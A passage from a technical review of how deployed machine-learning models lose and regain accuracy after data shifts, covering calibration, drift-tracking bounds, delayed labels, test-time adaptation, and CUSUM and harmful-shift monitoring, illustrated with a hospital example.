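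Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw the decline in the three models they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt change can't be the whole explanation. *FIRE* (2026) lists several suspected warning signs from earlier work, including inactive units and growing weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured both, and neither consistently tracked the decline.

A hospital model whose data change abruptly once or twice a year probably operates under conditions very different from those in these experiments, so loss of plasticity is unlikely to explain its first error spike. It could lengthen later spikes if the same network keeps learning for many years.

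### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

Many models output a confidence with each prediction. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If confidence fell along with accuracy after a shift, users would have some warning.

When only the relation between inputs and labels shifts, there is no such warning until the model relearns. The inputs are distributed as before, so a fixed model makes the same predictions with the same confidence. In the example that opened this section, accuracy falls from 90% to 78% while average confidence stays the same.

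In the influenza example, a model calibrated for ordinary times is about 70% confident that a coughing patient doesn't have influenza and 99% confident that a patient who isn't coughing doesn't have it. The outbreak brings more coughing patients, which lowers the model's average confidence from 95% to 92%, while its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

Su and colleagues found a similar mismatch for shifts in the inputs. On their largest collection, one standard network's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Across all their models and collections, confidence fell by 2 to 16 points. The confidence scores also became less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is a more serious problem because rescaling all the scores uniformly cannot restore their order.

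Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images until the same network's accuracy had fallen by as much as it did on new subtypes. Its average confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images, compared with 9.9 on the new subtypes. A shift that leaves inputs looking normal may therefore be more dangerous than one that visibly damages them, and the change-detection methods described later can't rely on confidence alone.

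However, a classifier's confidence doesn't always fall enough when images are visibly degraded. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud to satellite images and tested classifiers built on 16 pretrained networks. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet the classifiers remained so confident that a rule for withholding low-confidence predictions would have let nearly all their predictions through.

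Standard corrections help only partly. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and Dillon, 2019) found in a large comparison that adjusting confidence after training does not correct it enough under shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 models on realistic shifts, such as a change of medical scanner. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several models improved calibration further. But methods that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on the original data.

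Lehmann and colleagues found that averaging several models could not make up for the effects of heavy cloud. The two results are compatible because a method can be among the best available and still leave a model badly overconfident under a severe shift.

### How much change can a learner tolerate?

If the right rule changes too often, no learner can predict well. Suppose an opponent tosses a coin before each patient to decide whether "admit everyone" or "admit nobody" is the right rule. Past patients provide no information about the next toss, so every learner is wrong half the time on average. Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how slowly the rule must change for learning to work. In their model, inputs come from one fixed source, and the right rule may change slightly after every case. The drift rate, Δ, is the largest share of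 cases on which two consecutive rules may disagree.

The algorithm uses only the latest m cases and predicts with whichever rule makes the fewest errors on them. If m is too small, many bad rules still fit, which adds an error rate of roughly d/m, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. If m is too large, the oldest cases are out of date, because the right rule may have changed on a share mΔ of cases since then. The sum d/m + mΔ is smallest when m = √(d/Δ), which makes each term equal to √(dΔ).

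With d = 10 and a drift rate of one case in 100,000, the best window is about 1,000 cases and each term is 1%. This calculation omits constants and a logarithmic factor, so it shows how the quantities scale but doesn't predict their actual values.

The algorithm can keep its error rate at or below ε if the drift rate is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). Halving the permitted error rate requires drift to be roughly four times slower. Helmbold and Long also prove that no algorithm can tolerate a drift rate above a constant times ε²/d for two common families of rules, those with a straight boundary and those shaped like a box. Their simple method is therefore close to the best possible for these families.

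The constants are known for one simple case, a straight line through a fixed point that divides two classes. In *Incrementally Learning Time-varying Half-planes*, Kuh, Petsche and Rivest studied learners that change their rule only after a mistake. If an opponent turns the line in the most damaging direction at a drift rate of 0.01%, an ideal learner of this type errs on about 0.8% of cases and a simple practical one on about 1.3%. In simulations where the line turned in random directions, the ideal learner erred on only about 0.13%. Ordinary drift may therefore be much easier to follow than the worst case.

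Under constant drift, the error rate never reaches zero. Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues point out in *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift* that a learner that knew the right rule at one step could still err at the next, because the rule may have changed. Their model includes occasional large jumps as well as slow drift. It also allows the inputs to change completely from one case to the next, as long as few of them fall where similar rules disagree.

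Crammer and colleagues prove that a learner with N candidate rules can achieve an average error rate of about √(Δ ln N) if large jumps occur on average no more than once per 1/Δ cases. Their method divides the cases into blocks of about √(ln N/Δ) and starts learning again in each block. With 1,000 rules and a drift rate Δ of one in 100,000, a block is about 830 cases long. The proof allows for a jump by counting every case in its block as a possible error. One jump per 100,000 cases therefore adds at most 0.83 percentage points to the average error rate, so a learner could be wrong 830 times in a row after each jump and still have a low average.

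## How long does a run of bad predictions last?

After an abrupt shift, the length of a run of bad predictions depends on how late the true outcomes arrive, how many of them the system needs to detect the shift, and how many more it needs to relearn. Suppose outcomes arrive 200 predictions late, detection takes 30 cases with known outcomes, and relearning takes 300 more. For the first 200 predictions after the shift, every outcome that arrives comes from the old process, so the model keeps training on out-of-date cases and its measured error rate looks normal. The system detects the shift at about prediction 230, and the run ends at about prediction 530. In the emergency department, at 208 visits a day, that takes about two and a half days.

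The feedback delay counts only once, because outcomes arrive steadily after the first one. Sparse labels slow both detection and relearning. If the hospital records the outcome of only one patient in ten, detection takes 300 predictions and relearning takes 3,000, so the run lasts about 3,500 predictions including the delay, or 17 days. The table gives the run length for other combinations.

| Feedback delay | Every case labelled | One in ten | One in a hundred |
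|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| 200 predictions | 530 | 3,500 | 33,200 |
| 2,000 predictions | 2,330 | 5,300 | 35,000 |

Extra labels help most when few cases have a recorded outcome. If the hospital in the example starts recording every new patient's outcome as soon as the alarm goes off, the run shrinks from 3,500 predictions to about 980. Getting outcomes faster helps most when nearly every case already has one recorded.

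These calculations assume that the system waits for an alarm and then relearns from new cases. If it also reuses the 30 cases that set off the alarm, the run lasts about 500 predictions instead of 530. A learner that updates after every outcome needs no alarm, but its old data may slow it down for much longer than 30 cases. At the start of a task there is no shift to detect, so the same model would need about 500 predictions. The error rate falls during relearning, so a run ends sooner if a higher error rate is acceptable.

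### Late and missing outcomes

Real delays vary. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time from the first fraud on a card until the payment system blocked the card. The system blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day and most within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks later.

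The outcomes that arrive first may not be typical. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), fraud systems receive the outcomes of fraudulent payments fairly quickly, but those of most genuine payments only after a fixed waiting period. A model trained only on the early outcomes would greatly overestimate how common fraud is. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two classifiers, one trained on delayed outcomes and the other on investigators' quick checks of recent alerts. These checks help the system keep up with changes, but they miss any new type of fraud that raises no alert.

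*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the wait between a decision and its outcome, when a shift can go unnoticed. For some cases this period never ends. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) point out that in lending and medical screening, outcomes arrive only for the people the model accepted. Suppose a shift makes a lender's model reject a group of applicants who would in fact repay. Because the group gets no loans, the lender sees no repayments from them, and the model never gets the 300 cases it needs to relearn.

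Prati and de Faria estimate current performance by counting each pending case according to the model's predicted probabilities. On some real data, this recovered the model's recall (the share of positive cases it finds) but only partly corrected other measures. The estimate's bias depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, so the estimate is likely to be least reliable just after a shift, when models are often overconfident.

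In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much late labels reduce accuracy on four image streams. The largest contained 39 million photographs, which a network had to match to locations. Accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% when labels came 100 steps late, at 128 images per step. A delay of 10 steps caused about half of this drop.

Another of their streams consisted of yearbook portraits, in which men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s. When labels arrived without delay, accuracy dipped slightly and soon recovered. With a delay of 10 or 50 steps, it fell further and recovered later. With a delay of 100 steps, it stagnated until labels for the new kind of portrait arrived.

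Extra computation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Botos and colleagues had more success when they retrained the network on stored, labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones. This recovered all the accuracy lost to a 10-step delay on a stream of landmark photographs, but almost none of it on the yearbook portraits. The researchers attribute the poor result on the portraits partly to new fashions being hard to anticipate.

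Limited capacity for checking cases can also delay labels. Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, simulated a detector of malicious Android apps whose labels came from a slower analysis with a queue. They measured users' exposure by counting each malicious app once for every period it went undetected. Late labels raised exposure by about 50% on average, and by up to 75%. Provisional labels from an intermediate classifier reduced exposure by about 30% on average.

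Some systems can also revise a prediction while they wait for its outcome. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested 15 classifiers on six simulated and six real streams. On the simulated streams, longer waits for outcomes made the original predictions worse. Predicting each waiting case again after every 100 new outcomes recovered most of this loss. On the real streams, repredicting helped only where the data were changing.

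Revising predictions shortens a run of bad ones only when the decisions can wait. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* describes repeated predictions as infeasible for fraud detection and credit scoring, but Nguyen and colleagues show that a later check can be useful. The check cannot stop a payment that has already gone through, but it can lead investigators to block the card before the next payment.

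Theory treats delayed feedback differently depending on whether the data are random or chosen by an opponent. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show that delay adds to regret when cases are drawn at random from a fixed source. *Decentralized Online Big Data Classification* (2013) proves that, for one algorithm, this addition is at most the longest delay, so outcomes that arrive 200 predictions late cause at most 200 extra errors.

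When an opponent chooses the outcomes, delay multiplies regret rather than adding to it. A learner can cope by running 201 copies of the weighted forecaster in rotation, so that each copy sees its last outcome before its next turn. Each copy learns from only about 50 of every 10,000 cases. With 1,000 candidate rules, the limit on excess errors over 10,000 cases rises from 186 to about 2,600, compared with 386 if the delay only added 200. When abrupt shifts are occasional, delay does more harm than with random data but less than with an opponent, because it causes extra errors again after each change point.

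### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation trains a model on inputs alone while it is in use, so the model doesn't have to wait for outcomes. If it updates on every batch of inputs, it doesn't need an alarm either. The run of bad predictions then lasts only as long as relearning takes, but the model has to relearn from a substitute for the true error.

*Tent* (2020) introduced a widely used method of this kind. For each batch, the method slightly adjusts the model to make its predictions more certain, by lowering their entropy. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p ln p, summed over all classes, where p is the probability the model gives each class. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. Lower entropy often comes with fewer errors, but a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer.

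Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, ask how quickly such a model can recover. Let ε be the largest acceptable excess error, and δ the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. The recovery complexity, τ, is the smallest number of steps after a shift after which, at every step, the excess error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Each step is one batch of cases.

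The probability applies to each step separately. If δ is 1%, the definition allows scattered bad steps, but it also allows a 1% chance that the model never recovers. Zhou and colleagues also measure excess error against the best model that label-free training could reach near the starting point, and that model may itself be poor.

Recovery depends on how well the label-free signal agrees with the true error. For each batch, the label-free loss gives a direction in which to adjust the model. The true loss would give another, if the labels were available. These directions come from the gradients of the two losses, and Zhou and colleagues assume that

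inner product of the two gradients ≥ α × (length of the true gradient)² − ζ.

Here α measures how strongly the gradients agree, and ζ allows for a systematic error in the label-free one. The researchers prove a lower bound on recovery time for any method that sees only noisy label-free gradients, and an upper bound for a simple method that makes one update of fixed size per batch:

- Lower bound: τ ≥ constant × C / (Bα(√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²)
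- Upper bound: τ ≤ constant × C / (Bα²ε) × ln((D + ε)/ε)

B is the number of cases in a batch, C is a factor that grows with the correlation between cases, and D is a limit on the size of the shift. If ζ is zero, the lower bound also becomes a constant times C/(Bα²ε), so the two bounds differ only by the logarithm.

The lower bound comes from a problem in which the data after the shift follow one of two possible processes, and the learner must work out which one from noisy gradients. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise. Weaker agreement brings the two sets of gradients closer together, and the information in each batch is proportional to the square of the distance between them. Halving α therefore makes recovery take about four times as long. Halving ε makes it take about twice as long.

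Correlated cases add less information than independent ones. If the limit on dependence falls to a quarter of its previous value with each additional step between cases, the formula gives C = 5, so a batch of 64 cases may provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones. The size of the shift matters much less. With ε at 0.1, raising D from 1 to 10 roughly doubles the upper bound.

The bounds match only if the failure probability δ is treated as a constant. The full upper bound also has a factor of 1/δ, which the lower bound lacks, so reducing δ from 10% to 1% makes the guaranteed recovery time more than ten times as long. It remains unclear whether high reliability has to take that long or whether a better method or proof would shorten the guaranteed time.

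### Why recovery may be impossible

Averaging over many batches reduces random noise but not systematic error, so the upper bound assumes that ζ/(αμ) is at most εδ/2, where μ describes how steeply the true loss rises around its minimum. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, the limit is only 0.00025. Zhou and colleagues state that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when this condition fails, but their theorem proves only that the condition is sufficient for the simple method.

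The earlier example, in which a hospital policy reverses the right answer for 15% of patients, shows more directly that recovery can be impossible. The policy doesn't change the mix of patients, so the unlabelled data look the same with or without it. No learner can detect the change without labels, so a model that has learned the old rule will keep using it, with a 22% error rate, however long it trains.

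A small ζ excludes this example from the theory. If ζ is large enough to include it, the old model counts as recovered at once, although it is wrong on 22% of patients. The inputs haven't changed, so the old model is still the best label-free model and has no excess error under the theory's definition of recovery.

### Bad steps in a whole stream

The recovery time after one shift also limits the share of bad steps in a whole stream. Suppose K shifts divide a stream of T steps into K + 1 stable stretches. The model needs at most τ steps to recover in each stretch, so count all of these steps as bad, which gives at most (K + 1)τ. Each remaining step is bad with probability at most δ. The expected share of bad steps is therefore at most

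δ + (K + 1)τ/T.

With 10,000 steps, four shifts, a recovery time of 200 steps and a failure probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.01 + 5 × 200/10,000, or 11%. The formula counts five recoveries instead of four because a model trained on other data must also adapt at the start of the stream. Without that first recovery, the limit would be 9%. With 49 evenly spaced shifts, the limit would be 101%, and the model might never finish recovering.

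Most of the 11% could come in five runs of 200 bad steps each. If each step is a batch of 64 patients, one run covers 12,800 predictions, or about two months in the emergency department.

Zhou and colleagues extend this result to gradual change by treating a moving stream as a series of stable stretches and jumps. The extension works only if ε is larger than a constant multiple of D. A large abrupt shift needs a large D, so the theorem may guarantee only a weak target for such shifts. If the data are stable between jumps, the simple count above doesn't need this condition.

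### Why low regret allows long runs

A limit on the share of bad steps also limits regret. If the excess error is never above 1 and ε is 0.05, a limit of 11% bad steps keeps the average excess error to at most 0.05 + 0.11, or 0.16. The reverse isn't true, because regret measures only the total excess error. With 1,000 rules and a million cases, the weighted forecaster's guarantee allows about 1,860 excess errors. These could all come in a row and would raise the average error rate by only 0.19 percentage points. The longest run the guarantee allows grows with the square root of the number of cases.

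Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove a stronger version of this point for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Even with the best possible regret bound, a learner that chooses medical treatments could give infinitely many patients the worst one. They propose a guarantee called Uniform-PAC. With high probability, it limits how many times the learner's error exceeds each level, for all levels at once. This limits how long a run can last but not when it can happen.

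*Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a guarantee that also limits when bad predictions can occur. It bounds the error at each step t by an amount that can shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/√t. If the bound shrinks, a run of large errors late in the stream has only a small probability. Both guarantees assume that the environment doesn't change. After an abrupt shift, the step count would have to restart from the change point, which is also where recovery time is measured from.

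### Does the theory hold in practice?

Zhou and colleagues first tested their bounds on a model with one adjustable number, whose correct value jumped from 0 to 3. The table gives recovery times averaged over 100 runs. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

| Agreement, α | Batch size, B | Lower bound, steps | Measured recovery, steps | Cases used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
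| 0.05 | 16 | 59.0 | 322 | 5,152 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 15.6 | 77 | 1,232 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 4.1 | 19 | 304 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 0.7 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 65.2 | 323.5 | 324 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 16.3 | 82 | 328 |
| 0.20 | 64 | 1.0 | 6 | 384 |

Doubling the agreement cut recovery time to about a quarter, as predicted. Larger batches reduced the number of steps needed to recover but not the number of cases, so they do little to shorten a run measured in predictions. The simulation satisfies the assumptions by design, so it supports the mathematics but can't show whether real data satisfy them.

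They then applied Tent to three image benchmarks, each with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise or blur. Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions of every benchmark. The average gain was 23.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 14.1 on CIFAR-100-C and 14.7 on ImageNet-C. The measured agreement was positive on all three, but it didn't predict which benchmark would gain most. CIFAR-10-C had the largest gain and the weakest agreement, 0.066, compared with 0.705 on CIFAR-100-C. The tests measured accuracy, not recovery time, so they don't confirm the predicted times for real networks.

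Tent's results were much worse when neighbouring images were strongly correlated. The researchers reordered ImageNet-C with a setting whose lower values produce stronger correlation.

| Correlation setting | Measured agreement | Change in accuracy, points | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform order | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
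| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

At the strongest correlation, the average agreement turned negative and Tent collapsed. At a setting of 0.01, the average was still positive but there was no gain on three corruptions, so a positive average doesn't guarantee a gain on every kind of shift. Measuring agreement requires true labels, so a deployed system would need at least a small labelled sample to know whether adaptation was shortening or prolonging a run.

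Collapse is possible because entropy can fall without a gain in accuracy. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model can inflate its confidence in every prediction, or it can shift all its predictions towards one dominant class. *CAMA* (2026) proves that a related process occurs in models that link images with text. Corruption makes the internal representations of different images more similar, which biases predictions towards some classes, and lowering entropy then amplifies the bias. *Tent* acknowledges that too much progress on a substitute task can harm the real one but treats entropy as an exception, which these later results contradict.

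A run of bad predictions can become permanent if the model collapses. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that on long streams a model's accuracy can drop to a few percent and not recover. It proposes resetting the model to its original weights when a warning sign that doesn't require labels appears. But *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran Tent and two other methods on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without a reset, and none collapsed. Tent had the largest average gain. A longer or more correlated stream might have changed these results.

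Botos and colleagues compared training on late labels with Tent and three similar label-free methods, replacing one label-based update before each batch with a label-free one. On three of their four streams, even the best label-free method was less accurate than training on the late labels alone, at every delay they tried. On the fourth, a stream of yearbook portraits, it was up to 1.7 points more accurate. They suggest that label-free methods need a model that has finished its original training and plenty of data from a stable new distribution. A system has little data from the new distribution just after an abrupt shift, so late labels, once they arrive, may shorten the run of bad predictions more than label-free adaptation does.

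## How can a deployed system tell that its data have changed?

A deployed system can watch for a rise in its error rate, a change in its inputs, or both. The run-length example above allowed 30 labelled cases for detection. Whether 30 is realistic depends on how far the error rate has risen and how many false alarms the staff will tolerate.

### The CUSUM test

Suppose the emergency department's model normally errs on 5% of patients, and the staff want to know quickly if its error rate jumps to 30%. A rolling error rate would show the jump, but someone would have to choose the window. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, needs no window. It keeps a running score:

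1. Start the score at 0.
2. When an outcome arrives, add 1.79 if the prediction was wrong and subtract 0.31 if it was right.
3. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0.
4. If the score reaches 9.21, raise an alarm.

The points are natural logarithms of likelihood ratios. An error is six times as likely at an error rate of 30% as at 5%, so it adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the score. A correct prediction is 0.70/0.95 times as likely, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio, −0.31. While the model errs on 5% of cases, the score tends to fall by 0.20 per case and so stays near zero. At 30%, it tends to rise by 0.32 per case. The table shows the score during an unlucky stretch.

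| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Score | 0 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 1.18 | 2.97 | 4.76 | 4.46 | 6.25 | 8.04 | 7.74 | 9.53 |

The alarm comes at case 11. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the score always equals the strongest evidence for a change across all possible starting points. The last time the score was zero is therefore an estimate of when the change happened. In this example, the score was last zero after case 1, so case 2 is the most likely first case of the new process.

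### Detection delay and false alarms

A lower alarm level shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM reports the change 60 observations later. With a level of 1, it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

A simple rule describes this trade-off. If A is the average number of cases between false alarms, then

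detection delay ≈ ln A / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new process from the old one. This is the average, over cases from the new process, of the logarithm of how much more likely each case is under the new process than under the old. For a stream of right and wrong predictions whose error rate changes from q to r,

D = r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)).

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, describes each new case as adding D units of evidence on average, with the test stopping once the total reaches ln A. For a rise from 5% to 30%, D is 0.324. With one false alarm per 10,000 cases, ln A is 9.21, so detection takes about 28 labelled cases. For a rise from 5% to 10%, D is 0.021 and detection takes about 446 cases.

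| Error rate rises from 5% to | One false alarm per 1,000 cases | Per 10,000 | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 334 | 446 | 557 |
| 15% | 98 | 131 | 164 |
| 20% | 49 | 66 | 82 |
| 30% | 21 | 28 | 36 |
| 50% | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Reducing false alarms delays detection less when the rise is large. Making them ten times rarer adds about seven cases to the delay for a jump to 30%, but 111 for a rise to 10%. At 208 visits a day, one false alarm per 10,000 labelled cases is about one every seven weeks, and 446 cases take a little over two days. These counts include only labelled cases, so the feedback delay must be added.

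To a first approximation, as A grows, the rule also gives the shortest delay that any test with the same false-alarm rate can achieve. CUSUM achieves it only if it is set up for the right error rates. In the example, the test's score tends to fall whenever the error rate is below about 15%, so a rise to 10% would set off an alarm only by chance. A test designed for a rise to 10% would detect that rise, but it would need about 54 cases instead of 28 to detect a jump to 30%. A hospital that doesn't know how large the next rise will be is probably better off with this second test, despite the longer delay.

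Detectors that work from richer data can fall much further short of the limit. Itkin studied detectors that read a language model's output one token at a time and should raise an alarm when the model starts making things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught the start of fewer than a third of the false passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens when they did. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data and cannot be rescaled to recover the rest.

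### How a missed change hides the next one

Basic CUSUM requires the distribution of the data before a change. Many systems have to estimate this distribution from their own stream, and the estimate becomes wrong if they miss a change. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, call this problem endogenous confounding because the detector's own failures cause it.

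Suppose 30% of the first 500 patients need a bed, then 40% of the next 500, and then 35%. A detector that caught the first change compares the newest patients with the 40% group, a difference of five percentage points. A detector that missed it compares them with all 1,000 earlier patients, whose average is also 35%, so there is no difference to detect. More data from the mixed period won't help. With a single change point, waiting does help, because evidence keeps accumulating.

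Earlier analyses mostly avoided the problem by assuming that changes are large and far enough apart for a detector to catch each one. Gafni and colleagues drop that assumption. Their learner predicts the average of a noisy stream whose true average jumps at unknown times, and its regret is the total squared gap between its predictions and the true average. Their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM, works as follows:

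1. Keep all cases since the last restart, and predict their average.
2. Before each prediction, consider every way of splitting those cases into an earlier block of m and a later block of k. For each split, compute √(mk/(m + k)) × |difference between the block averages| / σ, where σ measures the noise in a single case.
3. If the largest of these values reaches the alarm level, discard the old cases and restart.

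The alarm level is √(6 ln n + c), where n is the number of cases since the last restart. The term c depends on the permitted number of false alarms and grows slowly with the time of the last restart. If the algorithm is allowed an average of 0.05 false alarms over its whole run, the level before the first restart is about 6.1 after 100 cases and 8.0 after 10,000. The level has to rise because a longer stream can be split in more places, which gives noise more chances to look like a change.

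An alarm level this high makes the algorithm miss small changes, and the researchers argue that it should. After 1,000 stable cases, it can't be expected to report a jump smaller than about 0.23σ, however long it waits. For yes-or-no outcomes, where σ can be set to 0.5, that is about 11 percentage points, so it would probably miss the rise from 30% to 40% in the example above. The harm is limited because a running average eventually adjusts to a change, though slowly. If a jump of size Δ follows m stable cases, the total squared error it causes is at most about mΔ², even if the algorithm never detects it. For a jump of 0.1σ after 1,000 cases, that is 10σ². A large jump adds more error per case but triggers a restart sooner, so the total is at most about σ² times the square of the alarm level, or roughly 51σ². Jumps close to the limit of detection cause the most total error, because they are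 large enough to add substantial error per case but small enough to take a long time to confirm.

Endogenous confounding stays limited for a similar reason. A change goes undetected only if it was too small or too brief to leave strong evidence. Gafni and colleagues prove that such a change reduces the evidence for the next one by an amount that grows at most logarithmically with the time since the last restart, so the algorithm can still detect later changes that are large enough.

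For a stream of T cases with S changes, none larger than J, they prove two limits on worst-case regret:

- Upper bound for this algorithm: constant × (σ²(S + 1) ln T + J²S)
- Lower bound for any algorithm: constant × σ²(S + 1) ln(T/(S + 1))

Both scale with S + 1, the number of stable stretches, because each stretch has its own average to learn. The algorithm does not need to know T or S in advance. It is not known whether any algorithm without that knowledge can close the remaining gap, which is of order ln S. If changes come as often as once every ln T cases, or about every nine cases in a stream of 10,000, the upper bound grows as fast as the stream and gives no useful limit on the average error.

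In simulations with five changes, regret grew in proportion to ln T, as predicted. One stable stretch lasted only ten cases, and in the run shown, the algorithm missed the changes at both ends of it but caught the next large one. The researchers also compared the rising alarm level with a constant level of 4.81 on streams with a single change. The constant level gave lower regret on short and moderate streams but higher regret on long ones, because its false alarms accumulated.

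On a record of processor load from Amazon's cloud servers, the algorithm had lower total regret than a 30-case sliding window and an average that gradually discounts old data, both of which adapted slowly after a large jump near the end. The evidence is modest because it comes from one record, with four change points that the researchers marked by hand. When they set σ to half of its estimated value, the algorithm restarted constantly and its regret diverged, but setting it four times too high did no comparable damage. When the noise level is uncertain, it is therefore safer to overestimate σ.

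### Detecting harm instead of change

A change in the data may not affect the error rate, so an alarm for every change would waste the staff's time. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose sounding an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a user-chosen tolerance. They call shifts that cause such a rise harmful and all others benign.

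Before deployment, their monitor uses a labelled sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's normal error rate. During deployment, it computes a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and updates this bound with each new label. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and labels may arrive late or in batches.

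The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. A hospital that ran an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each day's new patients would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that allow for continuous checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. CUSUM offers less protection because it limits only the average rate of false alarms and will eventually raise one.

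The monitor reacts slowly to late changes because it uses the running error rate. Suppose the model errs on 5% of its first 1,000 patients and on 30% from then on, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The running rate passes 10% only after another 250 patients, compared with 28 for CUSUM. If the change came after 10,000 patients, this would take 2,500 more, or twelve days, and the confidence bounds would add to the delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every case and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as any test does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another detector for harmful shifts, whose expected delay is shorter when the rise in error is larger.

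### What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

Labels may take months to arrive. Monitoring the inputs in the meantime can detect a change in the inputs themselves, but not a change only in how they relate to the outcomes. For example, the inputs looked the same as before when the hospital policy reversed the right answer for 15% of patients.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this with tests in two domains. None of its label-free measures moved when only the relation between inputs and labels changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the same limit and adds that nobody can estimate a model's loss of accuracy on new unlabelled data without further assumptions.

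Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, make such an assumption explicit. They train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input. The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to separate cases with large errors from the rest. Using labelled data, they choose a cut-off such that at most 20% of the cases above it are false flags, that is, cases whose true error is low. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and subtracts the share of false flags seen in the labelled data. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the result is too high.

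The limit on false alarms holds only if false flags don't become more common in deployment. In the researchers' experiments, this condition was met about half the time. When it wasn't, the share of false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point, which they consider too little to matter much.

On four collections of tabular data, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The researchers created these shifts by withholding certain groups of cases from training and then reintroducing them, which ensured that the inputs changed. In a harder test on US census data, they trained a model for each state on 2014 data and applied it to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and about 2% of its alarms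 were false.

A monitor like this would raise no alarm after the hospital's policy change. Its false-alarm guarantee would still hold, because the guarantee doesn't cover missed changes. So the absence of an alarm from a label-free monitor is weak evidence that a model is still accurate.

### Adding a few labels

A small number of true labels removes this blind spot. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. Another model, or the monitored model itself, supplies synthetic labels. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

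error rate against synthetic labels on the unlabelled cases + (error rate against true labels − error rate against synthetic labels, both on the labelled cases).

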